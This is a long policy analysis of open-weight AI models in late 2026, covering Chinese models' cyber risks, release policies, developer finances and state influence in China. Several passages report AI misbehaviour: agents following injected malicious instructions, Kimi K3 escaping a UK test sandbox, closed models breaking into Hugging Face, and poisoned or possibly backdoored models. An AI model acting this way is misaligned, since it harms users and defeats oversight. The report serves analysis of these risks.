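Moonshot ran this test itself, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that outsiders couldn't check the figures until the weights were released. AISI has since tested the filtered model, which refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. Each successful attempt cost about $42. If failed attempts on the small network cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success, including the failures. AISI had no unfiltered version for comparison, so the filtering may have helped somewhat, but the filtered model was still very good at hacking.

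Filtering training data works better for dangerous facts than for dangerous skills. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models from scratch on data without material related to biological weapons. The models remained largely ignorant of the subject even after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, far more than it takes to undo refusal training. A filtered model could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt. The method suits biology because a developer can remove a narrow set of papers and leave the rest of the model's knowledge mostly intact.

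### Is a Chinese open model dangerous to its users?

A company that builds a Chinese model into its products exposes itself to different risks, and the evidence for them varies a lot. Many companies have done this. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor built an agent with Kimi's help and that DoorDash uses a Kimi model for some routine work.

Censorship in DeepSeek's models is well established. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. This matters a great deal in a news summary or history lesson, but hardly at all in software that sorts invoices.

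CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions in prompt injection attacks, a figure that Remler highlights. But resistance varies by model. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open models it had tested, and an older Google model did as badly as the Chinese ones in the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier. Resistance probably depends more on how much effort a developer puts into security than on the country it works in.

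The best evidence on insecure code concerns one older model, DeepSeek-R1. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request contained nothing political, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. In either case the customer gets less secure code, and few people would think to test whether political terms in a request affect the code's security.

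Nobody has publicly demonstrated a deliberately planted backdoor in a leading Chinese model. This is only weak reassurance, because the House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how these models behave, and the poisoning experiments described earlier support that warning. Organizations that run a model on their own machines do not normally send data to its developer, but a backdoored model with access to email could still send files out. The remedy, as with prompt injection, is to limit what the model can access.

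Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment in Britain through a configuration mistake and reached the internet, but it caused no direct harm (OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026)). In a more serious incident the same month, closed American models broke into Hugging Face, so the problem is not unique to Chinese or open models.

### The argument after Kimi K3

Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter against restricting open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main argument is that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be stolen too, and that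 dependence on a few suppliers creates single points of failure.

The signatories make a good point about defenders, but it doesn't settle whether to publish, because a developer can give defenders a powerful model without giving it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Such selective access leaves out defenders whom nobody thinks to invite, such as a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, and the signatories' argument is strongest for them. The letter also never mentions China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out, although a Chinese model had set off the debate.

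Most of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and offers Kimi K3 through its own service. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used". Hugging Face hosts open models, Meta and Mistral publish them, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that build on them. By August the letter had more than 200 signatories, including DoorDash.

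OpenAI, Google and Amazon had also joined by then. OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models, and its own earlier release of open models shows its worries about them more clearly than the letter does. Before it published its GPT-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it, because they assumed somebody else would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that even this version was less capable in biology and hacking than OpenAI's closed model o3, and added little to what other open models could do. OpenAI had applied a marginal-risk test to its own product. It also lost few customers by publishing a model weaker than the ones it sells.

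Anthropic did not sign. It publishes no frontier weights and competes directly with Moonshot and Z.ai, so its warnings about them serve its business. That isn't a reason to dismiss its tests, particularly when AISI and CAISI reach similar results.

The combination of strong coding skills, low prices and weak guardrails alarmed security officials. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Officials don't sell models, but their agencies sometimes gain money and powers to deal with the threats they warn about. Some officials want to restrict Chinese models in America, which might protect American users, but criminals would still have the weights. Researchers quoted in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight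 models* (Shen, 2026) say Chinese officials face a similar problem, because anyone can use a published model to attack Chinese companies too.

### Publishing later, or with conditions

A developer can let selected defenders use a model before publishing its weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August, giving trusted partners access and launching a service that scans code for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of its weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Z.ai also said it had added software to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring don't protect anyone from a downloaded copy, and less than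 seven weeks after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues described the model as released without meaningful safeguards.

Moonshot's delays have been shorter. It scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 11 days after launch and K3.1 Pro's for 12. That gave AISI and CAISI time to publish a preliminary warning about K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, but many organisations need more than four days to install an urgent update. Moonshot also put K3 under a custom licence, which may influence companies but not criminals.

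DeepSeek published the most detailed policy of this kind on 3 December. Under the policy, DeepSeek approves a model's online service and the release of its weights separately, and it will test the model without its external guardrails before publishing any weights. It compares each model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

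- If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, the ordinary release procedure applies.
- If it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee.
- If it equals the leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis documents a safety margin below critical thresholds.

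This comes close to combining the marginal test with an absolute limit. Under the first rule, a model weaker than one already in circulation counts as adding little risk, and the third rule applies a fixed standard to any model that might be the first of its kind. DeepSeek's own experts will determine how strict that standard is, because the policy sets no numerical limits and doesn't commit the company to publishing its full analysis. If DeepSeek holds back a dangerous model, the benefit will last only until Moonshot, Z.ai or someone else publishes an equally capable one.

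## Can AI developers earn back what they spend?

Anthropic earns almost as much as it spends, but OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026. The two Chinese developers that publish accounts lose even more relative to their sales. All four must pay to build a model before they can sell it, and they have limited time before a competitor offers something similar for less.

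### What a developer pays for

Developing the next model is usually the largest expense. It includes researchers' pay, failed experiments and the final training run. This is a fixed cost, the same whether one customer uses the model or a billion. Serving customers is a variable cost, because each answer uses chips and electricity. With ordinary software, an extra user costs the maker almost nothing. Li Di, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, told 北京商报 (*透视大模型双雄中报*, 2026) that this difference pushes model companies towards charging for use, as cloud companies do. Security adds both fixed costs, such as an isolated building, and variable costs, such as running software that screens each request.

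In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, spent $2.4 billion serving customers and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). After serving customers, it had about 85 cents left from each dollar of revenue, and it spent 60 of those cents on computing and infrastructure for future models. Researchers' pay was an additional expense.

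### A worked example

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) for as long as it leads the market. After *m* months, the developer's result is

result = $400 million × m − $2 billion

The developer breaks even after five months. If a cheap equivalent appears after four months and forces the price down to roughly the cost of serving the model, the developer will have earned $1.6 billion, which is $400 million less than it spent.

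Real leads are about this long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The developer in the example would lose about $800 million with a 93-day lead and make about $300 million with a 177-day lead.

The table starts from a six-month lead and changes one thing at a time. The amounts are invented, except for the length of the suspension, which matches the one in June.

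| What happens | Development cost | Months of lead sales | Gross profit per month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | $2 billion | 6 | $400 million | $400 million profit |
| Copying brings a cheap equivalent two months sooner | $2 billion | 4 | $400 million | $400 million loss |
| The developer publishes the weights at launch | $2 billion | 6 | $100 million | $1.4 billion loss |
| The government suspends the model for 18 days | $2 billion | 5.4 | $400 million | $160 million profit |
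| Extra security costs $200 million and delays the launch by a month | $2.2 billion | 5 | $400 million | $200 million loss |

Copying costs the leader $400 million for each month of lead it loses. But even a rival that copies nothing catches up for less than the leader spent. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a rival that starts four months later needs about 29% less of it. Distillation saves the rival some of the remaining work.

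In the open-release row, other companies can host the model without paying to develop it, so the developer keeps only a quarter of its gross profit and would need 20 months to break even. A developer that publishes its best model therefore needs another source of income or a much cheaper model.

The suspension costs $240 million in lost gross profit, plus anything the developer owes for servers it can't use. The real suspension did much less damage to Anthropic's accounts because Fable 5 was only three days old and had little revenue to lose. That suspension fell entirely within the second quarter, when the company made an operating profit of $974 million.

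In the security row, the package costs the developer $600 million, of which $200 million is for the security itself and $400 million is from the delay. A theft that brought a cheap equivalent two months sooner would cost the developer $800 million, so the package pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 75 percentage points. Without the delay, it would need to cut the chance by only more than 25 points. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to choose protections that don't slow the work, even if the slower ones are better at stopping spies.

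### What the example leaves out

Some customers stay with their supplier for a time after a cheaper model appears. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, whereas the difficulty of switching lasts longer. A company that has built Claude Code into its testing and compliance procedures has to redo that work if it changes supplier. In the example, a developer that kept even a quarter of its gross profit after losing a four-month lead would make up the $400 million in another four months.

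Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. This figure is better evidence of growing demand than of whether customers will stay, because many of the contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

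Some of the research also carries over to the next model, so charging it all to one model overstates that model's cost. Epoch AI, in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, applied a test much like the example to GPT-5. In the model's four months as OpenAI's flagship, from August to December 2025, the company took in $6.1 billion and spent $3.2 billion on the computing used to generate answers, according to *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026). The gross profit of $2.9 billion probably didn't cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. Epoch AI still thinks GPT-5 may have been a good investment, because it attracted customers and investors and taught OpenAI lessons it could use in GPT-6.

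The next model usually costs more, however. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes Dario Amodei's explanation of the effect, which uses round numbers. A developer trains a $100 million model in 2023, which brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a $1 billion model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when it trains a $10 billion model. Each model earns twice what it cost, yet the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. This is a fair account of how a healthy business could show growing losses, but because the latest model is always the most expensive, a single failure could wipe out the profits of all the earlier ones.

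Falling costs both help and hurt the leading AI developer. Nicolas (2026) estimates in *The moat is moot* that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. A million tokens of GPT-3-level text cost $60 in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024. The leader can keep the savings as profit only while no competitor can offer the same capability. Nicolas concludes that individual models are commodities but that a laboratory can still earn money by repeatedly being first. This seems right as long as the laboratory can afford the next attempt.

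### Late-2026 accounts

The table uses adjusted results, which leave out share-based pay and some other items that don't reflect day-to-day business. The American figures come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and the Chinese figures come from 北京商报.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
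| Anthropic | July to September | $17.0 billion | About $2.5 billion profit | 15% |
| OpenAI | July to September | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss | −109% |
| Z.ai | January to June | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) | 1.96 billion yuan loss (about $290 million) | −206% |
| MiniMax | January to June | $117 million | $293 million loss | −251% |

The adjusted figures make every company's results look better. OpenAI's loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元* (2026), and including it would bring the loss to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's adjusted profit becomes an operating loss of $567 million after including share pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The American companies' revenues aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its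 share of some of them.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Most of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, instead blames the loss mainly on computing, but the company's operating expenses totaled only $17.5 billion, and its revenue nearly covered them.

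OpenAI's losses are shrinking relative to its revenue but still exceed it. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by almost half while its adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. Its forecasts deserve some caution. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the annualised revenue it reported in October, about $50 billion, was $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month earlier.

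Anthropic has purchase commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur around $448 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages about $26 billion a quarter, 50% more than its latest quarterly revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70% of its main infrastructure contracts, by value, cannot be cancelled. Anthropic has reason to sign such contracts, because capacity booked years ahead costs much less than short-term computing, on which it spent $5 billion in the third quarter. But if a cheap rival took a third of its customers, Anthropic would still owe most of the money.

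The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller. In the third quarter Anthropic's sales averaged $184 million a day, more than either company earned in six months. Both are growing quickly, but they spend more than twice their revenue on research and development. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan, according to 杨 (2026) in *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元*, and MiniMax spent $297 million, according to 卜 in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*.

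Their gross margins are also low. 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026) reports that Z.ai's fell from 50% to 26.4% in a year, which the company attributes to its shift from installing models on customers' machines to selling access through the cloud. MiniMax's was 17.9%. To earn the $400 million in the example, a developer would need monthly sales of about $1.5 billion at Z.ai's margin, compared with about $470 million at Anthropic's. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two best-known Chinese developers of open models, don't publish comparable accounts.

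### How much cheaper are open models?

For roughly similar work, the best open models cost about a third to two-thirds as much as the leading closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares list prices with scores on a widely used index of model ability. In September, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader, at 60% of its price. In a comparison with Fable 5, Mozilla reports a two-point gap and an open price that is 30% of Fable 5's. Mozilla has promoted open software since it was founded, but the scores come from an independent tester.

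Other comparisons give much larger price gaps because they match the models less carefully. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis that mixed strong and weak models, covered 358 models on one marketplace. It found that the median price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open models, and that this ratio had not changed measurably since 2023. A commenter on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* put DeepSeek's price at $0.43 per million input tokens in May, compared with $5 for Claude Opus 4.7, a larger and more capable model.

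The same comment cites an estimate that Anthropic keeps more than 70% of Opus 4.7's price as gross profit. If so, serving a million input tokens costs Anthropic at most about $1.50. Unless the cost is well below that, Anthropic could not match DeepSeek's price even by giving up its profit. Part of the price gap therefore probably reflects a bigger model, and part pays for research.

List prices can also mislead buyers, because a cheap model that needs three attempts at a task, or writes three times as many tokens, may cost more than an expensive one that gets it right on the first attempt.

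### How open developers pay their bills

Many developers of open models charge customers to run the models for them. Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue this way in the first half of 2026. But anyone else with enough chips can sell the same service. Fireworks, an American hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API in late March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Competition from hosts with no research costs may be one reason Z.ai's margin is thin, though a shortage of good chips could also explain it.

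Other developers charge for extras, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives as examples adapting a model to one customer's needs and building agents that carry out work inside a company. A developer can also give away its smaller models and sell its best one, as Mistral did with Mistral Large in 2024 and Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025.

Some large companies release open models to help sell other products. Nvidia publishes models that run on its chips, and Alibaba and Amazon rent out the servers. These companies can afford to lose money on a model if it leads to enough hardware or cloud sales, so they are hard for a company that sells only models to compete with.

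Philanthropy and governments pay for the rest. The Allen Institute for AI, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes its models with their training data. Switzerland used public supercomputers to train a national model and released the weights, data and code. Chinese developers also receive state support, which makes it harder to tell whether they could sustain their prices without it. A laboratory with public money doesn't have to break even, but nobody has yet used public money to pay for an open model at the frontier.

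Several developers have become less open as their models became more valuable. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019 but kept its later flagship models closed. It cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Meta could give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that new safety concerns would make Meta careful about what it published. By then Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and its competitors could use the resulting models for free. The safety reasons may be sincere, but commercial interests also favour less openness, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

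OpenAI, however, resumed publishing some weights in August 2025, and Mozilla reports that another unnamed "major US lab" returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. Brookings cites Linux and Android as free systems that support very profitable businesses. But most of that money went to companies that sold servers, phones and advertising, which suggests that open models may be a better business for a cloud provider such as Amazon than for a model developer such as Z.ai.

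### Do cheap open models undermine investment?

If buyers can get nearly the same thing for a third of the price, investors may stop funding frontier models. Investors took this fear seriously in January 2025, when Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value in a day after DeepSeek released R1. Cloutier and colleagues write that the same worry returned in 2026, with better reason. In their view, almost nobody did valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

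So far the investment has kept growing. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that spending on AI infrastructure averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways, motorways or electrification took. Competition has had a modest effect on prices. Lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, but its total revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Open models can't account for all of that reduction, because OpenAI was also cutting prices aggressively.

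This evidence counts against a collapse in investment, but it can't rule out a slower effect. Capable open models have been on sale for less than six months, and developers signed many of their computing contracts before that. Investors may also be wrong. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks the industry is in a bubble. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) argues that the revenue needed to justify the spending now looks implausibly large. If that is right, investment could fall sharply even without cheap competition, and people might wrongly blame open models.

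Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* uses OpenAI's finances to argue that models are becoming a commodity. The company's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025 while its cost of running models quadrupled. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a price war would reduce the margin, but so would serving far more free users or running more expensive models.

### Do they enlarge the market?

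A company that spends $10 million a year on a closed model could save $4 million to $7 million by switching to an open one at 30% to 60% of the price, if the work is equally good and running it costs nothing extra. Cheaper models also make new uses worthwhile, but if the price falls by 70%, customers have to use a little over three times as much before the industry's total sales grow.

Usage does seem to be rising that fast in some cases. MiniMax's customers consumed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, while its revenue rose 82% from the first quarter to the second. These periods don't match, but customers are probably getting much more use for each dollar. Some open models also reach people whom no closed developer was trying to serve. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.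 It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori.

These examples make it likely that open models enlarge the market, though they don't show by how much. Some of the 40 trillion tokens a day at Fireworks must be for work that customers would otherwise have given to a closed model. The strongest evidence would be how much open models have added to productivity in industries such as banking or manufacturing, but nobody appears to have measured this.

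### Which economies gain?

If cheap models did reduce investment in frontier AI, the United States would lose most, because it has the leading closed developers and most of their investors. Taiwan would sell fewer chips, South Korea less memory and the Netherlands fewer chipmaking machines. Countries that mainly buy AI would pay low prices for a while but might then see slower progress. China would close some of the gap with the United States, but its developers would also have less frontier work to learn from.

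If open models mainly enlarge the market, the benefits spread to whoever uses them well. Europe, Japan and South Korea have large industries and few frontier developers, so they have more to gain from cheap models than to lose in model sales. American firms that use Kimi, such as Cursor and DoorDash, gain too. China's developers have earned little money abroad. MiniMax, which makes most of its sales outside mainland China, earned about $71 million from those sales in six months. China may gain influence, and for that reason Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want the United States to support its own open models more strongly.

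For now, much of the money in AI goes to the companies that supply the computing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and that it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft. OpenAI's investors covered most of the difference, so they were subsidising both its users and its suppliers. Those suppliers are mostly American, and they are paid for running open models as well as closed ones. The United States would keep a good part of the gains even if its model developers never earned back what they spent, as long as the world kept renting American computers.

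## How far does the state lead AI development in China?

The Chinese government sets goals for AI, subsidises much of what the industry needs and can forbid almost anything a developer does. But private companies built most of China's leading models, and they have largely decided for themselves what to build, whose money to take and whether to publish the weights. "State-led" describes Chinese chipmaking better than it describes a laboratory like DeepSeek, which became famous with little or no direct help from the state. The term fits DeepSeek better than it used to, however, because state investors supplied 2% of the company's first outside funding, in June 2026, and 27% of its second, in October.

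### Plans, money and purchasing

China's national AI plans are closer to statements of ambition than to orders. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan in 2017 that aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. Its AI Plus programme, from August 2025, mostly promotes the use of AI in science, industry and public services. Neither specifies which model a particular company should build. Ministries, provinces and cities pursue the goals with their own money and rules.

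| Instrument | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| National targets | AI Plus programme | Over 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
| State investment funds | National AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) |
| Support for domestic chips | Third phase of the national chip fund, May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $51 billion) |
| Computing subsidies | Shenzhen's vouchers for training models | Up to 500 million yuan a year (about $75 million) |
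| Cheap electricity | Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Up to half off cloud providers' power bills |
| Public procurement | Price preference for goods made in China, from January 2026 | 20% |

Private spending is larger than most of these sums. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. The chip fund is much closer to that figure, and the government also puts pressure on chip buyers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

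Under the procurement rule, officials discount domestic bids when they compare prices. If a Chinese-made server costs 1.2 million yuan, they treat it as costing 960,000, so it beats a foreign one priced at 1 million.

Local governments were keen customers before that rule existed. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), cites a report that at least 72 of their agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. It's unclear how much DeepSeek earned from this, since anyone may run its models for free.

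Some state support is probably wasted. Data centres in the three provinces with cheap electricity were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

The state's most valuable help to AI developers may be its least visible. Meinhardt and colleagues emphasize decades of spending on engineering education and public research, which produced the people who now work at private laboratories. They find that the state has helped open-model developers mostly by creating good conditions, not by paying them directly. DeepSeek benefited from those conditions too, so the state helped it even if it received little or no direct support.

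### DeepSeek's money and choices

DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after the V3 model had attracted wide attention.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised over $7 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that Liang put in a controlling share himself, and that the top backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors the goal was still artificial general intelligence. That usually means a system that matches people at every kind of mental work, a very different goal from the factory applications that AI Plus emphasises.

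State-owned companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek's October funding round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* revealed the investors, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises the amounts.

State investors supplied about 19% of the money across both rounds. Together with the 2% and 27% figures, that implies a first round of roughly 50 billion yuan, including about 1 billion from the state. The national AI fund invested 1 billion in June, so it was probably the only sizable state investor in that round. It invested another 1 billion in October, when the state total rose to about 28 billion. Most of the increase therefore came from large state-owned companies rather than the AI fund.

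It's hard to say how much influence these investments give the government. A telecoms company or an insurer may only want a return, and a minority stake doesn't necessarily bring control. But the government can influence DeepSeek without owning shares, by regulating the company's releases and deciding whether its engineers may travel.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, the state could push the company into an expensive experiment, but the company could abandon it when it didn't work.

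DeepSeek has also changed how openly it releases its models. V3's licence restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but R1 came out a month later under a licence that allows almost anything. The release policy the company announced this December leaves approval of riskier models to its own ethics committee.

Other developers have closer ties to the state. Z.ai, for example, came out of Tsinghua, a public university, and had state investors well before DeepSeek did.

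### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Chinese companies seem to publish model weights mainly because they have benefited from it. A little-known laboratory gains credibility, job applicants and investors. Alibaba hopes that people who start with its free Qwen models will later rent its servers. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that chips are scarce, so a developer struggles to serve users while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those users.

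The success of open models also put pressure on other companies to release their own. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most vocal defenders of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

Government policy also supports open source. The 2017 plan already praised it, and a recent policy document encourages universities to count open-source work alongside publications when judging researchers. Chinese officials also use shared models for diplomacy, presenting them as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed systems. Wang Zhe of Beihang University and Xue Lan of Tsinghua make the economic argument that open models let developers explore different technical paths and spread the cost of development.

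Luong gives policy a larger role, describing the result as "state-directed open AI". Luong's main statistic is that the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number grew from 213 to 622. China's total grew about tenfold and America's about threefold, but America added more models (409 against 305).

The timing doesn't fit an explanation based mainly on policy. By 2022, the state had endorsed open source for five years, with few results in AI models. Then ChatGPT appeared, Washington restricted chip sales, and Meta released Llama, which many Chinese laboratories used as a starting point. Luong accepts that China may have adopted its approach as much from necessity as from preference.

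Companies have also kept models closed when openness stopped suiting them. Alibaba did so with Qwen3-Max, and Baidu with its newer ERNIE 5.0. Two of China's largest technology companies could hardly have done this so publicly if Beijing required openness. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that state support was substantial but not the only cause, which seems right.

Webster, who also worked on the Stanford brief, argues that Beijing could stop any model release it wanted to, so officials must have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable risks. He warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness", because Xi demanded security and control in the same speech. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests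 are more likely to do so.

### The two loops

Luong argues that openness could give China an advantage through two feedback loops, even if its best models stay behind America's. In the first, a company publishes a model, developers adapt it, other laboratories learn from the results, and the next model is better and spreads further. In the second, factories, delivery companies and robot makers use these models and generate data that nobody can collect from the web. That data improves later models, which businesses then use for harder jobs.

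Small models connect the loops. A camera that checks for faulty parts needs a small vision model trained on pictures from that production line, not a frontier model. Such a model is cheap to train and runs on ordinary chips, so the second loop would depend much less on the advanced chips that the United States restricts.

| Link in the argument | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Developers adopt Chinese open models | Over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Qwen; seven of the ten most downloaded in late 2025 were Chinese | Documented |
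| Laboratories build on each other's work | ByteDance made a popular video-captioning model from Qwen; DeepSeek used R1 to improve a Qwen model | Documented in individual cases |
| Industry puts open models to work | Shanghai AI Lab built a robot-control model on Qwen, but there is little data on factories | Partly documented |
| Model developers receive the resulting data | Chinese state media describe local governments' installations feeding back to DeepSeek's team | Mostly conjecture |
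| The data make later models better than rivals' | No published comparison of models trained with and without such data | Conjecture |

The fourth link is the weakest, partly because the models are open. A company that runs an open model on its own machines normally sends no data back to the developer, whereas the developer of a closed model at least sees its customers' requests. The factory may get better inspection software, but that doesn't help Alibaba improve Qwen unless the factory shares its data.

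Chinese experts are less confident about China's data than Luong's argument requires. Weinan E, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agrees that progress will depend more on good, varied data than on bigger models. But Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and holding its models back. China's data security law also limits what companies can share. The government has responded with a national data registry and accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset. These measures might help, but companies that list their data don't have to share it as a result.

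In Luong's example, cameras in a Guangdong factory helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repairs by 20% and saved a little over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. The saving is modest but useful, though it isn't evidence that an open model was involved or that the data left the plant.

Broader measures of AI use don't yet show a Chinese lead either. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, although its Chinese data were weaker. RAND found that American models received 93% of worldwide visits to language model websites in August 2025. These figures mostly reflect chatbot use, so they don't refute a theory about factories. A better test would follow a group of manufacturers over several years and record which models they used, where their data went and whether later models improved.

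### How China guards its own models

China's rules for AI services are mainly about content and control. A 2023 regulation commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI whose provisions include stronger monitoring of its risks. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) is a translation of an article from the Communist Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* in which a Chinese professor presents cybersecurity law as a way to protect AI's development as well as restrict it.

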